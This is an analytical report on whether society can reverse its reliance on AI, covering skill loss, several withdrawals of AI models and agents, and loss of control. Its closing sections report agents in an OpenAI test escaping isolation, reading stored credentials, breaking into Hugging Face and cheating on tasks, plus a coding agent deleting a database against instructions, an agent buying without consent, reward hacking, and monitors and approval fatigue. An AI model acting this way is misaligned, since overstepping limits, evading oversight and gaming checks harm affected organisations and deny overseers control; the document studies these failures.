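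Park and colleagues overstate how long recovery takes, even under their own assumptions. They say in one place that reaching half competence would take about 2,000 steps, but elsewhere they give 77.8 steps, which agrees with the equation if people start slightly above zero. The collapse took about 100 steps, so losing the skill and regaining it take similar amounts of time. Whatever length of time a step represents, these values don't support their claim that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover.

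The delegation equation contains a more serious obstacle to recovery. With the baseline values, people reduce delegation only if *H* is greater than *K* + *D*. Once they delegate nearly everything, this is impossible because *H* can't exceed 1. Nobody in the model then returns to practice by choice, so recovery requires someone to take the AI away. A real firm might go back to human work because an agent made expensive mistakes or customers preferred a person, but the equations leave out such reasons.

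The data behind the model can't confirm the threshold. Park and colleagues estimated the rate of forgetting separately for education, colonoscopy, navigation and aviation, each from a single observed decline that a simpler model without a threshold could fit equally well. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, but they used internet adoption in place of AI use, and many other things affected those scores. They describe the threshold as a hypothesis that long-term studies still need to test.

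### The supply of trained people

Recovery would be hardest if few people could still do the work or teach it. This could happen without anyone becoming less skilled, if firms gave agents the simple tasks that beginners used to learn from.

In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A job is exposed if AI can do many of its tasks. The figure compares groups of workers and doesn't measure dismissals, so much of the gap could come from posts that firms never filled.

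Wu looked for an effect on graduates and found none. Both results could be right if graduates who couldn't get jobs exposed to AI found other work. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now sells insurance is employed, but she isn't gaining experience as a programmer. Employment within each occupation matters more than overall employment for the future supply of skill.

Remote work could also explain the gap. Many exposed jobs, such as programming, are easy to do from home, and a firm whose experienced staff work at home may find it harder to train beginners and so hire fewer of them. Researchers could compare occupations that are equally suited to remote work but differ in their exposure to AI. If the gap is the same in the more and less exposed occupations, AI is probably not the cause, and giving up agents would probably not bring back the lost jobs for beginners.

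Suppose the gap is real and lasts, so that an occupation with 40-year careers takes on 19% fewer beginners every year. After ten years, its workforce would be only about 5% smaller, and the number of people with at least ten years' experience would not have changed, because they all started before the cuts. That number would begin to shrink only then, and a firm that noticed the shortage would need at least ten years to train replacements from scratch. It could recruit from other firms or abroad, unless they had made the same cuts. A 19% reduction would still leave most of the supply in place, so it is a much smaller threat than an end to hiring.

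### Relearning, letting skills go and regular practice

People who once knew a task can usually relearn it faster than a beginner can learn it. Park and colleagues allow for this with a larger *ε* for individuals, and cite research on how much people remember of their school Spanish decades later. Raising *ε* from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the time needed to recover to half competence from 78 steps to 28. Faster relearning helps clerks who are out of practice, but not successors who never learned the work and will also need someone to teach them.

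Some skills aren't worth keeping. Few people regret that clerks no longer calculate fares by hand, and calculators haven't made people broadly incompetent. A skill is worth keeping if people need it to check the agents' work, to take over when the agents fail, or to learn something more advanced. Liu and colleagues make the last point about fractions, which a calculator can handle but students must understand before learning algebra.

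Keeping staff in practice so that they can take over in a failure is worth roughly the chance of a failure multiplied by the loss they would prevent. If there is a 10% chance each year of an outage in which trained clerks would save €1 million, the company should be willing to spend up to €100,000 a year on keeping them in practice. It will probably spend less if travellers would bear most of the €1 million loss, for the same reason that it kept its agents when it refunded only a tenth of travellers' losses.

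Aviation shows that an industry can preserve a skill even when machines normally do the work. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that airlines have pilots fly by hand when the workload is low, and its rules require airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. But practice preserves only the skills that people practise. According to Park and colleagues, studies of airline pilots found that manual control held up well, but 38% of pilots in one study failed basic tests of keeping track of the aircraft's situation, which automation had largely taken over.

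A travel company would therefore have to let its clerks handle whole cases, including the choice of route and the dispute with the airline, not just enter the payment. In Park and colleagues' simulations, when *K* is 0.90, doing a fifth of all tasks without AI raises final capability from 0.16 to only 0.31. Such practice could keep the five remaining clerks competent, but it would not replace the 15 who left.

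## What happened when AI systems were withdrawn

Since 2023, governments and companies have withdrawn AI systems from their users several times. Each case is a rough test of how reversible the use had become. The withdrawals weren't planned as experiments, so they differ in who ordered them, how long they lasted and what people used instead. They also differ in how much was withdrawn, and switching off one model is a much weaker test than giving up agents for a task.

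### The Pentagon and Claude

The US Department of Defense started using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Claude was the first advanced language model cleared for classified military networks, and in early 2026 it was still the only one in use there. The department then demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

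On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's products. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using them, as ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* reports. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the Pentagon had to replace its main language model during a war.

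Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Sources date the designation differently. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, places it in February, when Hegseth announced it. A Reuters report in Air Force Times gives 3 March. According to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026), Anthropic received a letter on 4 March and the Pentagon made its formal statement on 5 March. The date makes little difference to the test, because the Pentagon missed the six-month deadline whether it ran from the order and ended on 27 August or ran from the formal statement and ended on 5 September.

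Much of the difficulty came from Maven, a platform run by the software company Palantir that the military uses to organise intelligence. Analysts used Maven to gather satellite images, drone footage and other data, then passed it to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, described this use as closer to a chatbot than to an agent acting freely. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, she said that Claude sat on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and could not trigger a weapon. Some developers had built agents to search large amounts of data, and many programmers used Claude Code, but for most users the withdrawal tested how much they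 relied on a system that summarised information.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing the model itself was simple. Maven also contained prompts and automated workflows that developers had made with Claude Code. These were harder to replace, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Any replacement also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, whose company sells security software to the government, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

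Users who had worked with Claude for months knew which of its answers needed a second look. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones, at least until they got to know it.

Many users didn't want to switch. According to the Reuters report, some staff delayed because they were still building workflows with Claude, and others prepared to return to it if the dispute ended. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement. One Pentagon official said that staff were obeying because nobody wanted to end a career over it. The official also said that people were now doing some of Claude's work by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel, which the official considered wasteful. This is the only sign in the case of anyone giving a task back to people.

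The Pentagon also let units apply to keep Claude beyond six months for critical work with "no viable alternative", according to a memo by its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, described in Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*. She told units to remove Claude first from the most sensitive systems, including those for nuclear weapons. Contractors had 180 days to certify that they had complied. A lawyer who advises such companies said most would find it very hard to prove they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain, partly because their software might include its open-source code. Lockheed Martin, by contrast, expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models.

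Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, said the move was about 90% complete and that he expected it to finish that month. He also said that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, 220 days after the order and 39 days after the first deadline, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

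But several people familiar with the work told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was part of Maven. Michael had a reason to report fast progress, while the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous and may have known only parts of the system. Nobody has published records that would show which account is right.

The 220 days are therefore only a rough measure of the technical difficulty. Kahn took the delay as evidence that such systems are "not just plug and play". But a war and hopes of a settlement also slowed the work, while a high-level order sped it up. If Saunders's estimate was right for ordinary circumstances, the Pentagon took about half the usual time or less. It may have hurried the security reviews, dropped some uses of AI or found that replacing a model took less work than Saunders expected.

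The Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' models. Within hours of the February order, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the classified networks. The Pentagon also signed contracts with Google and xAI. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. In March, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither opinion rests on a published test. Michael sensibly concluded from the dispute that the Pentagon should never have relied on any single model.

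Even this withdrawal may be incomplete. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a 20 November interview in which Michael was asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", and not for the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer is narrower than the 5 October statement and leaves open whether the Pentagon still uses Claude for something else.

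Trump's order failed to end the use of Claude outside the Pentagon. A California court ruled against the wider restrictions in August, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September, as MeriTalk reports. In October, the government's purchasing agency agreed a new discount with Anthropic. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports the company's claim that weekly users of its government product have increased about eightfold since February. Nobody has independently checked that figure, and it includes state and local governments, which the order never covered. Still, it suggests that other public bodies were using Anthropic's products more while the Pentagon was leaving the company.

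### Claude Fable 5

Switching off a single model can be much faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also released Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using either version. It announced the same day that it was disabling both for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

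The directive covered only foreigners, inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it was easier to cut off everyone worldwide. A supplier that runs a model on computers it controls can therefore switch it off quickly, but may not be able to switch it off for only some users.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, removing Fable 5 took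 away little that an attacker could not get elsewhere. When substitutes exist, ordinary users can more easily do without a model, but removing it also prevents less harm.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

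Anthropic's other models remained available throughout. A company that had connected an agent to Fable 5 on Wednesday could return on Saturday to the model it had used the week before. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned of a lasting burden for companies that build restricted models into internal tools and autonomous agents, because their software may send requests on behalf of foreign staff without anyone noticing. But the suspension came after only three days of public use, so few users had time to reorganise their work around Fable 5 or forget how to work without it.

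### OpenAI's September pause

A developer can also withdraw models from its own staff. OpenAI halted training, evaluation and much of the internal use of its most capable models after an agent in a training run gained limited internet access in September 2026. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but other reports give 20 September. The later date fits OpenAI's own account, in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

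OpenAI paused work on models inside its own research systems, but customers kept access to ChatGPT and Codex. A travel company whose agents ran on OpenAI's models would not have noticed the pause. The pause is evidence that a developer can interrupt its own work, but it did not test whether society can withdraw agents already in use.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company fixed the flaws and barred internet access before it resumed training. OpenAI therefore relied on agents for part of the work needed to end the pause in their use. People might have found the same flaws, but probably more slowly.

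An earlier pause better shows what restarting involves. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then examined each kind of work separately. Some kinds could restart under the new controls, and others needed further changes. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

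OpenAI's staff rely on agents more than almost anyone, as the adoption figures showed, so a long period without any agents would show how well such an organisation can still work. But the September halt lasted only 11 days and covered only the most capable models, so staff could presumably use older ones. OpenAI has given no figures for how much less its researchers accomplished.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

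Researchers measured how people coped when Italy lost access to ChatGPT in 2023. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy almost immediately. It restored the service about four weeks later, on 28 April, with clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and a step for users to confirm their age.

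In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, in Italy and other European countries, before and after the ban. They subtracted the change in the other countries from the change in Italy, a method called difference-in-differences, to remove the effect of events that affected all of Europe. Italian output fell by about 50% over the first two working days, then recovered.

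Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a rise in the use of tools that get around internet blocks by making a user in Italy appear to be in another country. Many Italians may have stopped using ChatGPT for two days and then gone back to it. Others could turn to products the order did not cover, such as Microsoft's Bing, which ran on an OpenAI model. The recovery therefore does not show that programmers quickly learned to work without ChatGPT.

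The size of the drop is also uncertain. In a later version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky used a larger sample of more than 36,000 users. They found that less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been losing time on poor answers from ChatGPT or experimenting with it instead of working. Either way, the first estimate of 50% should not be used as a measure of how much output programmers lose when AI is taken away.

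ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began. The chatbot could suggest code but could not run it or change files by itself. Programmers had written all their code without it the year before. A similar ban today would affect people who let agents write most of their code, including some beginners who have never worked any other way.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

Users can resist the loss of a particular model even when a newer one is available. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for more than a year. Many users complained that GPT-5 was colder. Some had treated GPT-4o as a friend or partner and described the change as a bereavement. OpenAI promised within about a day to bring GPT-4o back, and paying customers had it again within a week.

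On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested and signed petitions again, but this time the company went ahead. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI had reported about 800 million weekly users a few months earlier, so 0.1% could have been several hundred thousand people. The percentage also understated demand, because only paying customers could select the model and the figure left out anyone who had already quit in protest.

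Timing probably explains much of the difference between the two attempts. In August, OpenAI withdrew without warning the model that most people were using. By February, most users had spent six months with its successors, which OpenAI had adjusted to sound warmer. This gradual change made the second withdrawal easier for most people, though not for those still attached to GPT-4o.

OpenAI made both decisions. It had never published GPT-4o's parameters, so users could not keep a copy and could only complain or cancel their subscriptions. A supplier can easily withdraw a closed model, but the people who depend on it may have no way to reverse the withdrawal. GPT-4o's substitute could do the same tasks, often better, but it could not replace what some users valued.

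### Klarna's return to human staff

Almost all these withdrawals left people with some other AI system. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, came closer to reversing the use of AI for a particular task. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna estimated that this was the work of 700 full-time staff. The assistant could handle refunds and returns as well as answer questions. Klarna also stopped hiring for most jobs and let its workforce shrink as people left.

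In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the quality of its service had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always speak to a human. It started with a trial of two workers and planned to hire students and people in rural areas who could work from home.

Klarna reversed its policy of replacing people wherever possible but kept its AI assistant. Many reports nonetheless described this as the firm abandoning AI. By late 2025, the company put the assistant's output at the equivalent of about 850 full-time staff, more than before the change.

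Klarna could hire people again because many other firms still employ people in customer service. Most of its clerks had worked for outside contractors, who kept serving other clients. If every company had made the same cuts for ten years, Klarna would have been in the same position as the travel company after its long delay.

Reversal is even easier when a company acts early. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice system. The staff's union objected that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime to deal with them. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had misjudged how many people it needed, and offered the staff their jobs back. It did not need to recruit or train anyone, because the experienced staff had barely left.

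### Comparing the cases

| Withdrawal | Who ordered it | Time needed to stop | Time away | What people used instead | Level of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data protection authority | About a day | Four weeks | Other AI products, or ChatGPT through tools that hid their location | One product |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | Same day | Up to a week | GPT-5 | One model |
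| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | 15 days from announcement | Permanent | Newer OpenAI models | One model |
| Klarna's automated service, 2025 | Klarna | Did not stop | None | More human staff beside the AI | Part of a task |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Defense Secretary | 220 days, by its own account | Still out of military operations in November | OpenAI, xAI and Google models | One supplier |
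| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | US government | Hours | 19 days | Anthropic's other models | One model |
| OpenAI's most capable models, 2026 | OpenAI | About a day | 11 days | Probably older models | Several models inside one company |

The cases fit the rough times given earlier for each level fairly well. A supplier can stop a single model within hours. A very large organisation with strict security rules replaced its supplier in about seven months, so an ordinary company could probably do it faster. None of the cases shows how long it takes to give up agents for a task altogether. Klarna gave them up only partly, and the Pentagon's staff switched to Excel for only some tasks.

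These withdrawals were easy largely because substitutes were available. In the test for reversal, the benefit forgone is the difference in value between the system people give up and the best substitute. Suppose another supplier's model would save the travel company €1.9 million a year instead of €2 million, and that checking the new model costs €30,000. Over five years, changing supplier would cost €530,000, while giving up agents would cost €13 million, about 25 times as much. A company that changes supplier therefore shows only that it is willing to pay the €530,000.

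The withdrawals were also easier because the systems had not been in use for long. People had used Fable 5 for three days, and people in Italy had used ChatGPT for four months. Claude had been on the Pentagon's classified networks for little more than a year, and Klarna's assistant was about 15 months old when the company changed course. The losses of skill described in the last section could take many years to appear, because workers who learned their trade before AI arrived are still working.

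Brief withdrawals can understate or overstate the harm of losing a system permanently. Someone who expects a model to return in two weeks can postpone difficult work until then. But a sudden interruption gives people no time to prepare, so the first days may look worse than life without the system would be after a few months. The large drop in Kreitmeir and Raschky's first study occurred in those first days.

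The cases are also a biased sample, because governments and companies are more likely to withdraw a system when they expect to manage without it, and they often exempt the uses for which they can't. The Pentagon's memo, for example, explicitly offered exemptions for critical work with no alternative. Those uses would test dependence most severely, and if commanders think an agent is indispensable, they may never order its removal.

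A more informative test would be for an organisation that has used agents for years to do the same work without them for several months. Software companies are the obvious candidates because they have reorganised the most around agents. They also have the most to lose from such a test, so they are unlikely to volunteer.

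## Losing control of agents already in use

Controlling an agent means being able to know what it is doing, stop it, correct it, and undo what it has done. An organisation can have one of these abilities without the others. Anthropic stopped Fable 5 within hours, but switching the model off did not reverse what customers' agents had done with it over the previous three days.

The third step of the argument is about effective control, the practical ability to do these things in time and without unacceptable losses, rather than formal control, which is only the right to do them.

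*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and how well people and institutions can understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. It treats recovery separately, since people may be able to repair a harm they failed to prevent. There is no agreed way to measure either side of the gap. Even a widening gap would not prove that control had become inadequate, because the safeguards may have had a large margin to begin with. Delegation alone is not a loss of control, as long as people can still change the arrangement.

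### An off switch that stops deliveries

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to order its supplies. The agent places 400 orders a day, and 100 of them are for things patients can't do without, such as insulin. The hospital has kept two buyers from its old purchasing office, and each can place 40 orders a day by hand. The wards hold enough stock for three days.

| Ability | Formal control | Effective control |
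|---|---|---|
| Know | Staff may read the record of every order | Two buyers have time to check only some of them |
| Stop | A manager may switch the agent off at any time | Most deliveries stop too |
| Correct | The hospital may demand a repair from the supplier | The supplier needs two weeks to make and test one |
| Undo | Staff may cancel or return an order | They can't return what patients have already used |

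One day the agent starts ordering too many surgical gowns, which wastes €5,000 a day. The manager can switch it off with one click, but the two buyers could then place only 80 orders a day, 20 fewer than the essentials alone require. Some wards would begin to run out of supplies after three days, and temporary buyers would take ten days to arrive. The sensible choice is to put up with the waste until the supplier repairs the agent, so the manager has lost effective control over it even though it has never resisted an instruction.

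The hospital could regain that control without changing the agent. A third buyer would raise its capacity to 120 orders a day, enough for all the essentials. It could also keep a larger stock, or have ordinary software repeat last week's orders whenever the agent is off. Each of these measures costs money every year and seems wasteful in years when nothing goes wrong, so a hospital that adopted the agent to save money may well cut them.

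### Degrees of loss of control

Some definitions of loss of control are broad enough to include the surplus gowns. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, which experts from many countries wrote, requires that people have no clear path to regaining control.

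In the *Loss of Control Playbook* (November 2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues tried to organize these definitions. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, and kept the 12 specific enough for them to estimate a cost. They then proposed three degrees of loss of control.

| Degree | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, fairly easy to contain, with losses below about $1.4 billion | A coding agent deleted a company's database in 2025, although its user had told it to change nothing |
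| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, which is permanent | Human extinction |

The $1.4 billion threshold comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall in the middle category and the other four end in extinction. Stix and colleagues consider deviations undesirable but don't count them as loss of control proper. They classify a second case from 2025 as a deviation too. A user asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest version of a product, and it bought one without asking, even though OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before purchases.

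The degrees are meant to combine severity (how many people a failure harms and how badly) with persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). But Stix and colleagues use the same estimate of economic cost for both, so their scale can't represent a small harm that is hard to stop. The hospital's wasted gowns cost €5,000 a day, and the total would take centuries to reach the threshold. The failure would therefore count as a deviation, which is supposed to be easy to contain, even though the hospital can't safely stop it for ten days. The degrees are more useful to a government deciding which failures need national preparation than to an organisation checking its own agents.

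They also leave out slow losses of human influence that involve no malfunction. Stix and colleagues do warn that people can lose control so gradually that nobody can say when it happened, and that some small deviations may be early signs of larger failures.

### When approval becomes routine

The hospital could require a buyer to approve every order before the agent sends it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this kind of oversight wears down the people who do it. One result is approval fatigue, in which users get so many permission requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve.

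They give several reasons. The person who approves an agent's actions is usually also using it to get a job done, and so has to check the agent while trying to finish the work. Agents produce plans, explanations and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they are more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

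A buyer who spent one minute checking each of the agent's 400 daily orders would need 6 hours and 40 minutes a day. If 1% of the orders are wrong, a buyer who approves everything without reading it will still be right 99% of the time. The four daily mistakes may not be discovered until a ward opens the wrong box weeks later, so the buyer sees no sign during the day that their attention has lapsed. A high approval rate isn't evidence of a lapse either, because a careful buyer with a good agent would also approve nearly everything.

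The faster an agent acts, the less useful it is to review its work afterwards. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that an agent can act across many systems at once, so a small mistake can spread through an organisation's work. By the time a buyer notices that an agent has misread a stock count, the agent may also have changed next month's budget.

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an older form of this problem, which she called an irony of automation. Operators of an automated plant must step in when something unusual happens, but automation deprives them of the practice they need to do this well. The loss of skill described earlier therefore also makes the hospital less able to know what its agent does and to correct it.

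Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make the agents worse. Developers often treat customers' approvals as a sign that an agent did well, and may train later versions on those approvals. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these will make the next reviewer less careful. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a possible feedback loop and don't claim that anyone has observed all of it in a product.

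Their case draws on many studies, but much of that research concerns chatbots and older kinds of automation, or relies on programmers' self-reports. It doesn't establish how often people who approve an agent's actions at work miss a serious error. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often, which is some evidence that people can move to a better way of supervising.

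A critic might also expect people to adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission partway through a plan. They also think agents are improving faster than people can adjust to them. The difference between agents and search engines is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't rule adaptation out.

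Some of the proposed remedies reduce the number of approvals. The hospital could let the agent reorder usual quantities from known suppliers and send only unusual orders to a buyer. If there were 25 of those a day, the buyer could spend ten minutes on each. The hospital could also plant errors to test the checks. If it inserted 20 wrong orders in a month and the buyer caught 6, it should expect about 70% of similar real mistakes to get through.

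These remedies have drawbacks. Managers could use the results of planted errors to judge staff, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. There is also early evidence that users dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less. A supplier competing for customers therefore has a reason to leave out such safeguards.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

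In the most serious known incidents of 2026, agents did things nobody had authorised. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had tried to isolate the test systems from the internet, and many of the agents from one another. The agents still communicated through an internal service meant for other purposes, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised exchanges between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

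The agents were searching for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Many agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating but carried on because they misjudged how OpenAI would mark it. The intrusion did not improve their scores.

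OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the affected service by 8 July, but agents set up a new message board and regained internet access the same day. The alert that led to a full investigation came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

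| Incident | Date in 2026 | Scale | Time to discovery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 10–13 July | Agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories | Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | OpenAI stopped the tests and isolated the main model |
| OpenAI's research systems | 12 May–19 July | Agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access credentials | 68 days from the first message to the decisive alert | OpenAI repaired the systems, added restrictions and delayed some training |
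| A German wiki | By June | More than 15,000 edits | Moderators were deleting pages in June; the public learned of it in September | The editing stopped |
| Other organisations | Notices sent by 26 September | More than 100 organisations notified | OpenAI was still searching its records in the autumn | Hugging Face remained the most severe case found |

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, but outside researchers revealed the activity on the wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that the activity stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI visited the site. The researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI staff had found out and stepped in. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI later said it had treated such behaviour mainly as a subject for research publications. A second Fortune article (2026) described activity on more sites, including nearly 30 edits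 to a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had built.

One part of an organisation can know what its agents are doing while the people who need to act do not. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't grasp what the messages on the board meant, even though a team at their own company had seen the board in May. A wiki's moderators know even less, since they see only unwanted edits and may not know whose agents are making them.

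TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) attributes the figure of more than 100 organisations to OpenAI. OpenAI has said that in some cases models merely used internet access in unintended ways, so the figure doesn't mean that agents broke into 100 companies. The number may grow. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that OpenAI was searching through about 50 petabytes of data and expected this to take months.

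OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to examine the Hugging Face breach, but it limited them to about a week of events and excluded the separate intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require permission to run the models, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data.

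OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for using forbidden methods. In one case, an agent assigned to recreate a program gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. This resembles the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues fear, because the reward was based on apparent success and not on how the agent achieved it.

### Tests and ordinary products

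The breach at Hugging Face is weak evidence about agents that companies already use, because it came from agents in a test. OpenAI had deliberately given the test systems weaker safeguards than its products, to find out what the models could do. It had also told them to exploit software, and the agents that drove the incident used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning. A hospital's ordering agent would normally have none of these features. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during tests before release.

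The deleted database and Operator's purchase came from ordinary products. Those failures were much smaller than the ones in test systems, and Stix and colleagues considered them easy to contain. The known cases suggest that product failures have been both smaller and more visible.

But products may also have failures that nobody has traced to an agent. OpenAI has security staff, detailed records of its agents' reasoning and the computing power to search 50 petabytes of data, yet it took weeks to understand what was happening on its own systems. The hospital has two buyers and a list of orders. Its agent is less capable and has fewer ways to cause harm, but the hospital would also have fewer ways to discover that something was wrong.

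### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer can switch off a closed model, but not an open-weight model that others have downloaded. Each download is a complete working copy that its owner can run without contacting the developer and can copy again. The developer can remove the file from its website, ask other sites to do the same, and change the licence, but none of this switches off a copy on someone else's computer. A new licence might give the developer formal control over such copies, but the developer has no practical way to find them.

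If a developer discovers that its open-weight model recommends dangerous drug combinations, it can publish a corrected version, but only users who hear about it and install it will benefit. Users can also train their copies further to remove safeguards that the developer built in.

Open weights increase control for some people and reduce it for others. If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no supplier can withdraw or change the model without the hospital's agreement. But the developer and the government can no longer stop every copy at once, the way Anthropic stopped Fable 5.

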